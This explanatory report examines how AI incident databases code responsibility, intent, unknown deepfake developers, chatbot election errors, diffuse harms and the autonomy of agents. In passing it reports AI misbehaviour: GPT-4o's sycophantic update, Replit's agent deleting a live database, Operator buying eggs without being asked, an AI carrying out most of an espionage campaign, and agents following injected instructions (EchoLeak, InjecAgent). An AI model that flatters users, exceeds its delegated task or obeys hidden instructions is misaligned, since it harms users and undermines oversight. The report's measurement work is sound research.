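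The coders also assumed the worst when a report did not establish whether harm had occurred. When a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong. The study is therefore a poor guide to realized harm. Li and colleagues also seem to have grown more careful about cause. In an earlier draft, they wrote that most incidents "are caused by" use-related issues, but in the published abstract they wrote "are associated with".

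The MIT causal taxonomy instead has separate fields for the entity responsible, its intent and the timing. MIT reports that about half of the incidents in its tracker were tagged as intentional. In the older codes hosted by the AI Incident Database, the share is 42% (416 of 988). If those codes had stayed the same, about 63% of the incidents added since then would have to be tagged as intentional for the share to reach half of the tracker's 1,600 incidents. A growing share of deepfakes could explain the increase, since deepfake video generation is now the most common purpose in the tracker, but so could changes in how the language model codes incidents.

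The intent field records whether someone "pursuing a goal" expected the outcome, without specifying whose goal, so "about half" is not the share due to misuse. In the hosted codes, only 283 incidents are in the malicious-use domain, so at least 133 of the intentional ones are in other domains. One example might be a company knowingly training on private data.

The entity field does not identify whose intent was involved. Coders named AI as the main cause in 699 incidents, a human in 281 and "other" in 8. At least 127 intentional incidents must therefore have AI as the main cause, even if every human and "other" incident was intentional. The Claude Code campaign could easily be coded the same way, since Claude carried out most of the work and the outcome was expected. The record would then read "AI, intentional", although it was the attackers who intended the harm.

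## Deepfakes and modified open models of uncertain origin

Coders knew whose model was involved in the espionage campaign and the Grok case, but they often don't know this for deepfakes, which are AI-generated or altered media that show a real person doing or saying something they never did. A deepfake can circulate without any trace of the tool that made it. Even when investigators find the tool, it may be a copy of a freely available model that an unknown person has retrained, and several parties could then count as its developer.

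### The Arup fraud

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer (CFO) in the UK, about a "confidential transaction". According to Dezeen, the employee then joined a video conference in which a fake version of the CFO asked for 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts. The transfers totaled HK$200 million (about $25.6 million). The employee discovered the fraud after raising the matter with headquarters. Police described the case in February without naming the company, and the public learned in May that it was Arup (Prakash, 2024, *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*).

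Accounts differ on how much of the meeting was fake. Holmes, in *Multi-million pound deepfake fraud reveals the danger posed to businesses*, describes a call with several people, one of whom used deepfake technology to look like the CFO. Dezeen reports that the fraudsters impersonated several other employees too. Kurashima (2025), in *Arup Deekfake Scam Forensic Analysis*, writes that every other participant was a generated video. All three accounts are secondhand, and outsiders have no recording to check them against.

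Arup confirmed that the fraudsters used fake voices and images, but no public account names the software. *Arup Deepfake*, a page by the security vendor PurpleSec, states that nobody has announced an arrest or identified a perpetrator. It also states that the attackers used only publicly available video and audio, which is hard to establish without knowing who they were.

The quality of the fake doesn't narrow the list of tools much either. The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) reports that cloning a voice takes only 20 to 30 seconds of audio. A coder can therefore record the use of fake media as established, based on statements from the police and the victim, but has no evidence about who made the tool.

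### Entering an unknown developer

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has coded this gap in two ways. In an older copy of its record *Alleged Deepfake CFO Scam Reportedly Costs Multinational Engineering Firm Arup $25 Million*, editors listed "Unknown deepfake technology developers" and "Unknown deepfake app" as the system's developers and deployers. Fields meant for people and organizations therefore included an app but not the scammers.

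The current version on the AI Incident Database's *Arup* page lists "Scammers" as the deployer. The developers are now "Deepfake technology developers" and "Synthetic audio generation technology developers". Editors have also inserted "purported" before "deepfake technology" in the description. The date is still February 2, 2024, which is apparently when the police held their press conference, not when the transfers were made.

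These changes follow the editors' guide, in which Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use a general class instead of creating an "Unknown" entry when the class would be informative, and to leave the name out when even the role is uncertain. They give high priority to replacing old "Unknown" tags that don't indicate a useful role, because these tags distort totals.

"Scammers" is a clear improvement because it identifies who used the tool. The new developer entry is less helpful. It adds almost nothing, since somebody must have developed the deepfake technology, and it leaves out "unknown", which was the one informative word.

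The label is also ambiguous because editors use the same classes alongside named companies. A crash involving a Waymo car, for example, should have both "Waymo LLC" and "Automated driving system developers" in the developer field. The AI Incident Database's *Deepfake technology developers* page lists the Arup fraud, fake nude images of students at Westfield High School in New Jersey, and fake celebrity advertisements for cookware. The Westfield description names an app, Clothoff, as an alleged implicated system. The description of a disinformation network on the same page names ChatGPT and DALL-E 3. Using this label to count incidents with unidentified tools will therefore include cases in which a source named the tool.

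Someone who searches for a single label will also miss cases. Editors of the AI Incident Database have used alternatives such as *Unnamed deepfake technology developers*, *Unknown deepfake technology creators* and *Unknown AI developers*, the last of which was still live in August 2026. In at least two other scam records, they entered "Synthetic audio generation technology" as the developer. Atherton and McGregor rightly warn that merging such labels can change the totals without any new incident.

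Even the victim field can lead to double counting. Arup's page lists a second incident, which covers a survey on deepfake scams against American and British businesses and mentions Arup's loss as an example. A count of incidents that harmed Arup would therefore include the same fraud twice.

In *Why We Need to Know More*, Turri and Dzombak (2023) compared the fields of several databases. Under responsible parties, the AIID had a field for the system's developer, while AIAAIC had only "Operator(s)". An AIAAIC editor would therefore enter the scammers and not have to record that the developer was unknown. This avoids a meaningless label, but readers can't see that the developer's identity is missing. AIAAIC may have added a developer field since then.

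Better fields in a coding scheme won't by themselves give coders the names to enter in them. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 AIAAIC incidents from 2023 and 2024, found that AI developers and the organizations that adopt their systems seldom disclosed incidents themselves.

A blank developer field can mean that nobody looked, that the sources omitted the developer's name, or that investigators tried and failed to find it. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to an editor from facts that nobody can obtain. The identity of the tool used in the Arup scam may be unavailable if the police have evidence they haven't released, or unobtainable if nobody recorded the call and the scammers are never caught. A coder usually can't tell which applies, but can enter "unknown", the reason if a source gives one, and the date of the last check. Later editors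 would then know which cases to revisit after an arrest or a trial.

### Counting incidents by company

The developer is unknown in almost half of incidents, according to an older page of the MIT AI Risk Repository's incident tracker. The repository reports that systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of the tracker's incidents, after a sharp rise since 2022. The two groups probably overlap a good deal, but the figures do not show by how much.

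The same older page ranks OpenAI first among developers, with 14%, and Meta second, with 10%. These are shares of the incidents involving one of the ten most frequently reported developers. They leave out unknown developers and all smaller companies, so 14% is not OpenAI's share of all AI incidents.

Suppose a database has 1,000 incidents, 500 of which have no identified developer, and one company is identified in 50. That company's share is 5% of all incidents, or 10% of those with an identified developer. Its true share could be anywhere from 5%, if it had no part in the other 500, to 55%, if it was involved in all of them. Neither extreme is likely, but the data alone can't rule out either one.

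Names are also more likely to be missing for some kinds of incident than for others. Someone misled by a chatbot normally knows which chatbot it was, but the target of a deepfake may see only the finished video. Suppose a chatbot company and an image-generator company are each involved in 100 incidents, and reporters identify the first in 90 cases and the second in 20. The chatbot company will appear to have 4.5 times as many incidents, although the real numbers are equal. Ignoring the unknowns, or dividing them in proportion to the known cases, would preserve this error. Any ranking of companies should therefore include the number of unknowns, listed separately for text, images, audio and video.

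The "around half" figure is also limited because journalists cover only some incidents and, as Atherton told TIME, not all of their stories reach the database. Deepfakes could be overrepresented because a faked celebrity is easy to notice and write about.

### Watermarks, metadata and detectors

Technical evidence can sometimes identify an unknown developer. A watermark is a pattern in an image, video or recording that people don't notice but software designed to detect it can find. Finding one is good evidence that a particular company's model made or edited the material, unless someone has copied the watermark onto it.

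A missing watermark is harder to interpret, because the mark may have been removed. Suppose a coder thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain company's generator made an image. If the company marks every image and the mark survives 80% of the time, finding no mark should lower the estimate to about 8%. If people run the generator on their own computers and most of them remove the mark, so that it survives only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 28%. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, a study of image models that people have modified to depict real individuals, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) suggest that watermarks could help identify the base model behind an illegal image, but note that this may not work if people who run the model on their own computers can remove them.

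Provenance metadata is information attached to a file about how it was made and edited. A digital signature can show that this information has not changed since it was added. That makes the metadata very useful when present, but screenshots don't preserve it and some websites strip it from uploads. Hawkins and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic media to use techniques such as watermarks or metadata. The rule should help identify products whose makers comply, but a scammer can choose a different tool.

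Detectors look for signs of AI generation in the material itself, so they don't depend on anyone having marked it. No single error rate describes them, because results vary with the detector, the generator, and any compression or editing. A detector that does well on clean clips from familiar generators may do much worse on a compressed recording from a new one. How much a positive result proves also depends on how common fakes are among the clips being checked:

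chance that a flagged clip is fake = (share fake × detection rate) / (share fake × detection rate + share genuine × false alarm rate)

The table assumes a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips. These rates are illustrative.

| Share of checked clips that are fake | Chance that a flagged clip is fake | Chance that an unflagged clip is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 10% |
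| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |

The same detector result can therefore be strong evidence about a video that already looks suspicious but weak evidence about one picked from an ordinary news feed. Atherton and McGregor warn that a detector's output alone may not justify stating as fact that material is AI-generated. A record that relies on a detector should give the detector's name and version, the result, and the error rates on similar material, or "unknown" if nobody has measured them.

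Even a correct flag shows only that some AI tool was involved. Other software is designed to identify the generator, but unless it can return "none of these", it has to pick one of the generators it was built to recognize. It could easily attribute a privately modified model's output to the wrong generator.

None of this helps an outsider with the Arup fraud. A video call leaves no file to examine unless someone records it, and even a recording would have passed through the conferencing software's compression. If police seize the fraudsters' computers, the programs on them would probably be better evidence of which tool they used than any analysis of the video.

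### The trade in models of real people

The developer field can be hard to fill for a modified model, even when the tool is on a public website. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Users can fine-tune it, or train it further on new examples, to imitate a particular style or person.

Most of the models in the Oxford study by Hawkins and colleagues use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The fine-tuner leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small additional set, called an adapter, that changes what the model produces. Online guides suggest that 20 images of a person, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory and about 15 minutes can be enough to train one. Anyone who downloads an adapter also needs a compatible base model to use it.

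Hawkins and colleagues first searched Civitai, a site for sharing image models, for every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". An initial check showed that almost all of these were meant to produce photorealistic images of identifiable people. They found 34,439 such models, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times between the site's launch in November 2022 and December 2024, an average of about 430 downloads each. The 100 most popular models accounted for only about 10% of these downloads, so demand extended beyond a few famous people. One of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

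To find out which base models people were using, the researchers then searched Civitai and Hugging Face, a general site for AI models, for names that included "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux". Stability AI makes Stable Diffusion, and Black Forest Labs makes Flux. After removing rarely used models and simple copies, the researchers judged from each remaining model's name and description whether it was meant to depict a real person.

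| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Deepfake variants | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Deepfake variants on Civitai | 799 | 1,085 |
| Deepfake variants on Hugging Face | 11 | 186 |
| Downloads of deepfake variants on Civitai | 759,049 | 721,705 |

About 96% of these deepfake variants depicted women. Flux had been available only since August 2024, yet its deepfake variants had almost as many downloads on Civitai as those for Stable Diffusion. By December, 44% of the new Flux adapters on the site were made to depict real people.

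This second search covered 1,884 deepfake models on Civitai, equivalent to about 5% of the 34,439 "Celebrity" models. For most of the 34,439, the study therefore establishes the host and the intended subject but not the base model. A coder examining a particular model could often find its base in the description. During the study, Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, whose parent company makes competing closed image models. The paper discloses this, and the counts come from public data that others could have checked.

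The totals count tools and downloads, not images or victims. A downloader may have made no images or thousands. Hawkins and colleagues deliberately generated no images themselves. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy" and well under 1% were tagged "nude", but uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags because Civitai prohibits sexual depictions of real people. The totals also exclude models that people trade privately.

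Under the AIID's rules, an incident with synthetic media requires real-world use or distribution tied to harm or near harm, so most of these models would count as issues at first. The OECD would probably call them hazards. Publishing a tool for depicting a woman without her consent arguably violates her rights even if nobody uses it, but counting each of the 34,439 uploads as an incident would overwhelm every other category in the AIID without showing how many people were harmed.

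### From the base model to the user

Suppose someone uses a Flux adapter to make a fake nude image of a woman. Black Forest Labs chose the training data for the base model and released the model's parameters. The fine-tuner collected photos of the woman and trained the adapter. Civitai stored the adapter and made it searchable. The user generated the image, either on their own computer if it was powerful enough or through an application that ran the model for them, and then posted it. One person may have done several of these things.

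The AIID's developer field can list Black Forest Labs and the fine-tuner, and arguably Civitai as a supplier, but it would not show which of them only hosted the adapter. If an editor enters only one name, the choice will depend on which of them the news story happened to mention.

Hosts should have their own field because their decisions can matter. Hugging Face's policy prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents. Civitai's rules focused on the images shown on the site, so a model could stay up if its sample pictures were not suggestive. Civitai also prohibited photorealistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce them. That suggests enforcement can work, although people who make such models may share them elsewhere. Because hosts change their rules, a coder should record the policy that applied when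 the user downloaded the model.

Four fields would cover most of the chain:

- **Base model:** the original model and its developer.
- **Derivative:** the modified model or adapter, its version, and whoever made it.
- **Host:** the site from which the user or application obtained the derivative.
- **Operator:** whoever ran the model, which may be an application or a person using their own computer.

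The person who requested the image can stay in the AIID's deployer field, with any information about intent in a separate field. The coder should mark each of the four entries "known", "suspected" or "unknown". "Known" requires direct evidence, such as an admission, company logs or the file itself. "Suspected" requires a named source with a reason specific to the incident, and a system's visual style or popularity is not enough. Everything else is "unknown". If someone used an unmodified model, the coder should enter "none" for the derivative.

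The table applies these fields to Arup, the Westfield images and an invented case in which police find an adapter on a suspect's computer. In the invented case, the adapter's documentation names Flux as its base model, and several sites, including Civitai, offer the same file.

| Field | Arup fraud | Westfield images | Adapter on a suspect's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Unknown | Unknown | Flux, known |
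| Derivative | Unknown | Unknown | Adapter's name and version, known |
| Host | Unknown | Unknown | Civitai, suspected if the suspect had an account there |
| Operator | Scammers, identity unknown | Clothoff, suspected | The suspect, suspected |

The Arup column is nearly empty because there is little public evidence. In the Westfield case, an allegation about the app supports coding the operator as "suspected", but it supports nothing further up the chain, because the app could run its own model or someone else's. The coder needs to rate confidence separately for each field, since a single rating for the whole record would make the adapter case look less certain than it is, or the Westfield case look more certain than it is.

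Users can also combine several adapters, so the derivative field should accept more than one entry. Company totals should exclude suspected entries or show them in a separate column. Otherwise, one reporter's guess that a popular model was involved could end up in its developer's statistics.

### Whether to name the base developer

One reason to name the base developer is that omitting it can hide a common origin. Suppose students at 40 schools make fake nudes with 40 adapters from 40 pseudonymous uploaders. A database that records only the fine-tuners would show 40 unrelated developers, even if every adapter needed the same base model. People reading those records would have little reason to ask whether the base developer should change its next release.

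Hawkins and colleagues suggest that base developers use stronger filters on sexual content and remove more explicit images from the training data, but concede that easy fine-tuning limits both measures. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that reporting should span the whole supply chain because open weights make it harder for the original developer to observe incidents.

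However, the base developer may have had no control over anything that happened after the download. It can't suspend a user's account or switch off a copy on someone's computer, and a fine-tuner may have deliberately removed the model's safeguards. If the base developer is then listed under "alleged developer", many readers will take that as blame, although Atherton and McGregor caution that a high count does not measure culpability. Counts also rise with popularity. Two versions of Stable Diffusion together had 5 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face alone, so some misuse would be likely even if the model were no easier to abuse than its rivals.

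Rates are easier to compare than counts, but the Oxford study's rates of 29% for Flux and 7% for Stable Diffusion may still partly reflect timing. All the Flux models date from a period when people were uploading deepfake models much faster, while the Stable Diffusion models go back to 2022. The search also depended on the base model's name appearing in the title, and uploaders of celebrity models may have included "Flux" more often than "SD". The gap is large enough to justify a closer look at Flux, but it doesn't show that Flux is four times as prone to misuse.

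On balance, databases should name the base model's developer whenever the evidence identifies it, but they should do so in the base-model field and leave it out of the general developer total. The record should also state whether the base model had relevant safeguards and whether someone removed them. Researchers could then find every incident involving a given base model without treating its developer as responsible for each one. The general total should also include the developer if a source links the harm to something the company did, such as training the model on explicit images of real people.

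## Wrong voting answers and other harms without identifiable victims

When chatbots give wrong answers about voting, testers can name the chatbot that gave a false deadline, but they have not found a voter who missed the real deadline because of it. In most deepfake cases, by contrast, investigators know the victim but not the maker of the tool.

### The test before the 2026 midterms

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. Gardner (2026) explains in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the researchers asked common questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. They covered 63 close races and had collected 151,872 answers by late October. The error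 rates come from a sample of October's answers, and Gardner does not give its size.

In that sample, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics stated a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated facts in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If every product answered equally many questions, the other four averaged about 7%. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on weighting the products equally, and weighting them by number of users would probably bring it closer to ChatGPT's rate.

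According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Anthropic's point is fair, and Meta raised it about an earlier test. In CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*, a Meta spokesperson says the public product mostly answered the same prompts by directing users to official sources. But other companies' apps also use the developer interface, so a wrong answer there can still reach voters. A record should therefore state the deployment surface, meaning where people encountered the system, and testers should publish a separate error rate for each surface.

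A second study, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models in June with 15 voter questions for each of ten states. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) conducted it for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 64% of the English questions accurately and completely, compared with 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. As in the first study, the researchers used the developer interface for Claude, which they caution may lack the election safeguards of the consumer app. The second study does not settle the matter for Claude, because missing safeguards could partly explain its poor results in both.

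The two studies also differ in which answers they count as misleading. De la Fuente and colleagues coded 12% of English answers as outdated or inaccurate and said these could mislead. They coded another 16% as incomplete, which under their rules means correct at its core but still able to leave a voter with a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. If incomplete answers count too, 29% of English answers (after rounding) could lead to a lost vote, about five times Gardner's 5.9%.

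### Incident, hazard or test result

Meta's model, Muse Spark, twice gave the Institute's testers the wrong date for Election Day 2026, November 4 instead of November 3. The right code for that answer depends on what happened afterward.

| What happens next | AIID | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Only a tester sees the answer | Issue | Hazard |
| A voter plans to go on November 4, but a neighbor corrects them | Incident (near harm) | Hazard |
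| A voter arrives on November 4 and cannot vote | Incident | Incident, if the lost vote counts as a violation of rights |

The first row describes both studies. Neither counts as near harm under the AIID's rules, because the testers were never going to act on the answers. The OECD's definition of a hazard is easier to meet because it includes a "circumstance" as well as an event, as quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). The products that gave testers wrong dates were also answering the public's questions in the same weeks, which could plausibly have caused people to lose their votes.

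The test result is evidence of the hazard, not the hazard itself. If a company had found the same error in an unreleased model, no voter would have been at risk. Coders should enter "hazard" and record in a separate field that testing revealed it.

The people harmed in the last row of the table are hard to identify. A voter who arrives at the polls a day late may not remember where they got the date. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) point out that researchers can't recover what a chatbot would have answered last month. They conclude that nobody can study after the fact how a chatbot's answers affected voting.

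### Estimating the number of lost votes

A population estimate can at least show how large the harm might be:

lost votes = users × questions each × share of answers that could mislead × share of those that cost a vote

*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May poll in which 15% of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots. With roughly 170 million registered voters, that is about 25 million people. If 10 million of them each asked two questions about how, when or where to vote, chatbots would give 20 million answers. At Gardner's rate of 5.9%, about 1.2 million of these could mislead someone. At the 12% that de la Fuente and colleagues found, 2.4 million could.

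Nobody has measured the last figure in the formula. The table shows what happens as it changes.

| Share of misleading answers that cost a vote | Lost votes at a 5.9% error rate | Lost votes at a 12% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 120 | 240 |
| 0.1% | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 1% | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| 10% | 120,000 | 240,000 |

Using a different study changes the result by a factor of two. Using a different poll changes it slightly more, since Metaxa and Engler cite one in which 39% of voters were at least somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections. The result varies by a factor of a thousand depending on the value assumed for the unmeasured share, so more precise error rates would barely improve the estimate.

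That share is easier to think about in steps. Someone given a wrong deadline for mail ballots loses their vote only if they vote by mail, see no correct date elsewhere and have no other way to vote by the time they find out. If those chances are 20%, 25% and 20%, the share is 1%. All three figures are guesses, but researchers could study each of them, for instance by asking people whose ballots arrived late where they had looked up the deadline.

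An ordinary survey could easily miss voters misled by wrong answers. If 12,000 registered voters, or about one in 14,000, lost their votes this way, a random sample of 10,000 would have roughly an even chance of including none of them. So the fact that nobody has found a misled voter is weak evidence that there were none.

These totals may be too high. De la Fuente and colleagues deliberately chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies, where models are more likely to be out of date. The estimate is also only a rough figure for votes lost to errors. It ignores people who voted because a chatbot gave them the right information, so the net effect of chatbots on turnout could be positive.

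### The sycophancy update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it, in the company's words, "overly flattering or agreeable", a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI rolled the update back within days. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI suspected the cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including some meant to make better use of users' feedback and ChatGPT's memory.

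Sidhu and colleagues' list of open problems includes how to count harm from one model when it is spread across many people. Counting every affected user as an incident would be absurd, because even a small fraction of ChatGPT's users would outnumber all the other incidents in the AIID. But if editors count the update once, it has the same weight in the totals as a single wrongful arrest.

One record is still the better choice, because one company made one change on a known date and could reverse it. The record should not imply that everyone who used ChatGPT that week suffered harm. Many people probably got a more flattering answer about a recipe or an email and lost nothing. If a user had stopped taking medication because ChatGPT praised the idea, that would deserve its own incident, linked to the record of the update. The coder would need evidence that the update caused the praise, since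 chatbots can flatter users without it.

Wrong voting answers can't all be grouped into one record on the same grounds, because they share a subject but may need quite different fixes. Some come from a model relying on old information. In the June test, for example, DeepSeek based its answers to 20% of the English questions on past elections. Other wrong answers concern one state's rules.

Sometimes many errors share a source, even across companies. In October 2026 a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had fabricated survey data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) counts 869 answers in its test that quoted the firm's polls, covering 15 races and all seven products. The chatbots had mostly taken the numbers from websites that collect polls. Filing these answers by product would produce seven records and hide the shared source, so editors should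 open one record for the fabricated polls and list the seven products in it.

The AIID's but-for test is harder to apply because major poll trackers, including The New York Times, had also published the numbers, so many voters would have seen them without a chatbot. Someone else started the deception, and the AI products spread it to more people.

### Harm that builds up across events

The fake polls also caused epistemic harm. Their readers may not have lost money or a vote, but some will have been misled about how close a race was.

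Harm of this kind is often diffuse, with many people each bearing a small part, and it can also accumulate over repeated events. The AI Democracy Projects (2024), which tested chatbots before an earlier election, warned that hundreds of small mistakes could frustrate voters until they gave up. Suppose a voter gets six confusing answers and stays home. If any one of those answers had been missing, the voter would probably still have stayed home. None of the six would then count as a cause under a but-for test applied to each in turn, even though together they kept the voter from voting.

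Music streaming has better numbers. According to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), the streaming service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which on peak days is more than half of all uploads. At that rate, about 33 million would arrive in a year. A single track causes no harm that a database could record. But these tracks make up 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, meaning they did not come from genuine listeners.

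If AI tracks account for 2% of streams and 85% of those streams are fraudulent, then fraudulent plays of AI music make up 1.7% of all streams. A service that divided royalties in proportion to plays and did nothing about fraud would pay €17 of every €1,000 to the people behind those plays. Each musician would lose very little, and most would never notice. The share of royalties diverted measures this harm much better than the number of uploads, which would make it look more than ten times as large.

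The MIT AI Incident Tracker's severity scale misses harms without identifiable victims because it rates incidents one at a time. Adding up the ratings doesn't help, since a thousand "negligible" ratings could mean a thousand small losses or none at all.

The rating can also depend on how editors divide events into incidents. Suppose a scale rates one lost vote as negligible and a thousand as moderate. A thousand lost votes would be rated moderate if an editor put them in one record, but negligible if each voter had a separate record, although the harm is the same.

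### Grouping, population fields and monitoring

Grouping incidents, as the AIID does with variants, solves the problem of division when the incidents share a cause, as with the sycophancy update and the fake polls. It helps much less with voting errors in general, because editors can't group victims whom nobody has found.

A field for the affected population would let one record show the scale of an incident without counting it as many incidents. It needs at least three numbers: how many people used the system, how many received the faulty output, and how many suffered harm. For the voting answers, an editor could enter 10 million users as an assumption, about 1.2 million faulty answers as an estimate, and "unknown" for harm. With only one number, readers would probably take 10 million users for 10 million victims. Each entry should also include its method and a range. Researchers should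 not add up these figures across records, since the same person may have used more than one of the chatbots.

The third remedy is to measure the problem outside the incident database. Metaxa and Engler want researchers to ask chatbots the same questions every day or week and keep the answers. Their project, AI Watchman, does this weekly for hundreds of topics. It detected an apparent rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer questions about abortion while Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication, and the rate returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler don't claim to know why. The news was unlikely to report such a change, so an incident database would probably have missed it. Abazorius (2026), in *Q&A*, describes a similar project at MIT, which tracked chatbots' answers about the midterms in real time.

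Monitoring is expensive and needs large samples to detect modest changes. With 1,000 answers a month, a fall in the error rate from 14% to 12% could easily be due to chance. Test accounts also lack the stored memory that can change a real user's answers. Above all, monitoring measures answers, not their consequences, so it would not make the most uncertain figure in the estimate of lost votes any more certain.

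Even so, it is the best of the three for voting answers and AI music, because the main question in both cases is how often something happens. The AIID could hold one issue record for the voting errors, with the population fields and a link to the monitoring data, and open a separate incident if a misled voter comes forward. Surveys of people with late or rejected ballots would also be useful, and election offices could run them without help from the AI companies.

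## How two studies coded the autonomy of AI agents

A chatbot that gives a voter the wrong date has no effect unless the voter acts on it, but an AI agent can delete a file or send an email itself, sometimes before anyone has seen what it is about to do. Coders therefore need a field for the autonomy level, meaning how much the agent did between points of human involvement. Two collections from 2026 have this field. The Agent Incident Registry (AIR), built by Kumar and colleagues, uses four levels, and the Carnegie Mellon study by Wang and colleagues uses two.

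### What each study collected

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 source channels, including incident databases, security advisories, academic demonstrations, and press and legal records. They found 602 candidates and merged duplicates, leaving 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. They required each record to have a source they could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. The event also had to involve something specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority, which excluded deepfakes and ordinary text-only jailbreaks. They gave each campaign one record, however many people it affected.

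They code separately how an event became public and whether anyone suffered a consequence.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild (an observed attack or attempt) | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure (no attacker involved) | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure (a flaw reported so that it can be fixed) | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

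A successful test on a live product is coded as demonstrated rather than realized, unless it affects a real party. One research demonstration is coded as realized because attacker-controlled code ran on the computers of 16 people who had not consented.

The 92 safety failures are probably the most useful part of AIR for people who design tests. Kumar and colleagues compared AIR with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every InjecAgent case involves an attacker who hides instructions in a tool's response. An agent could therefore pass all of them and still delete a database it wasn't asked to touch.

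Wang and colleagues started from the 3,754 records that the AIID and AIAAIC held in June 2026. They searched these for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and the words "agent" or "bot" in titles. Removing duplicates left 950 candidates. The team excluded 255 that did not involve an agent, caused no actual failure or harm, or did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it. Two coders applied these rules to a test batch of 50 candidates and agreed with a kappa of 0.85.

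The team checked 280 of the records its search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 eligible incidents, equal to a third of the 695 that remain. All 23 fitted the study's existing categories of failure, but the missing incidents could change the totals.

The two collections therefore contain quite different records. Disclosures and demonstrations make up 59% of AIR, and most of them would not meet the Carnegie Mellon requirement of actual failure or harm. The Carnegie Mellon definition of an agent is also broad enough to include companion chatbots. Another difference is that the AIR team's employer sells security products for agents. Kumar and colleagues disclose this as a conflict of interest that could affect which records they collected and how they coded them.

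### Four levels or two

In AIR, the coder enters the highest level of independent action shown in the event.

| AIR level | What it covers | Boundary example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The system acts within an interaction the user started | EchoLeak |
| Approval-gated copilot | A consequential action or tool connection needs explicit confirmation | None given |
| Semi-autonomous | The system takes consequential actions without approval for each, within a task the user delegated | Replit's coding agent, which deleted a live database |
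| Fully autonomous | The system keeps choosing and acting with no person checking at the time | Remoteli, a bot that published posts based on text it monitored |

Kumar and colleagues coded EchoLeak as "assistant" because Copilot retrieved the malicious email while responding to a user and had no ongoing task of its own. It is the least obvious of these cases because the victim never had to click on the email, which makes the attack sound highly autonomous.

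Wang and colleagues code autonomy as low if the user directs or takes part in the work and is involved each time the agent contributes something. They code it as high if the agent takes the lead and people only delegate, approve or observe. In one low-autonomy case, a journalist spent two hours trying to steer Microsoft's Bing chatbot back to ordinary search. In a high-autonomy case, another journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Wang and colleagues coded 453 incidents as low and 242 as high.

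They considered finer distinctions, such as whether the agent needed approval or ran in the background, but found that incident reports rarely document these consistently. With two bands, low and high, their coders reached a kappa of 0.95 on 139 incidents. If that sample had the same mix of low and high as the full set, the coders disagreed on about three incidents.

That is excellent agreement, but the two coders had written the codebook together and revised it over more than sixteen rounds. Someone who had only the written definition might code less reliably. For example, the study uses GitHub Copilot's code suggestions to illustrate high autonomy, although a developer accepts each suggestion. Accepting a suggestion could count as approving what the agent proposes, which is high autonomy, or as being involved in every contribution, which is low.

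Kumar and colleagues report no agreement statistic for AIR because its labels were not checked independently. One curator made or settled the original labels, and a second person then reviewed all 487 records with those labels in view. Omitting the statistic was the right decision, since a reviewer who can see a label will probably accept it unless it is clearly wrong, which would have inflated the agreement. The review could still catch mistakes throughout the registry, whereas the Carnegie Mellon team double-coded only a fifth of its incidents. But nobody knows how often two people working separately would choose the same one of AIR's four levels.

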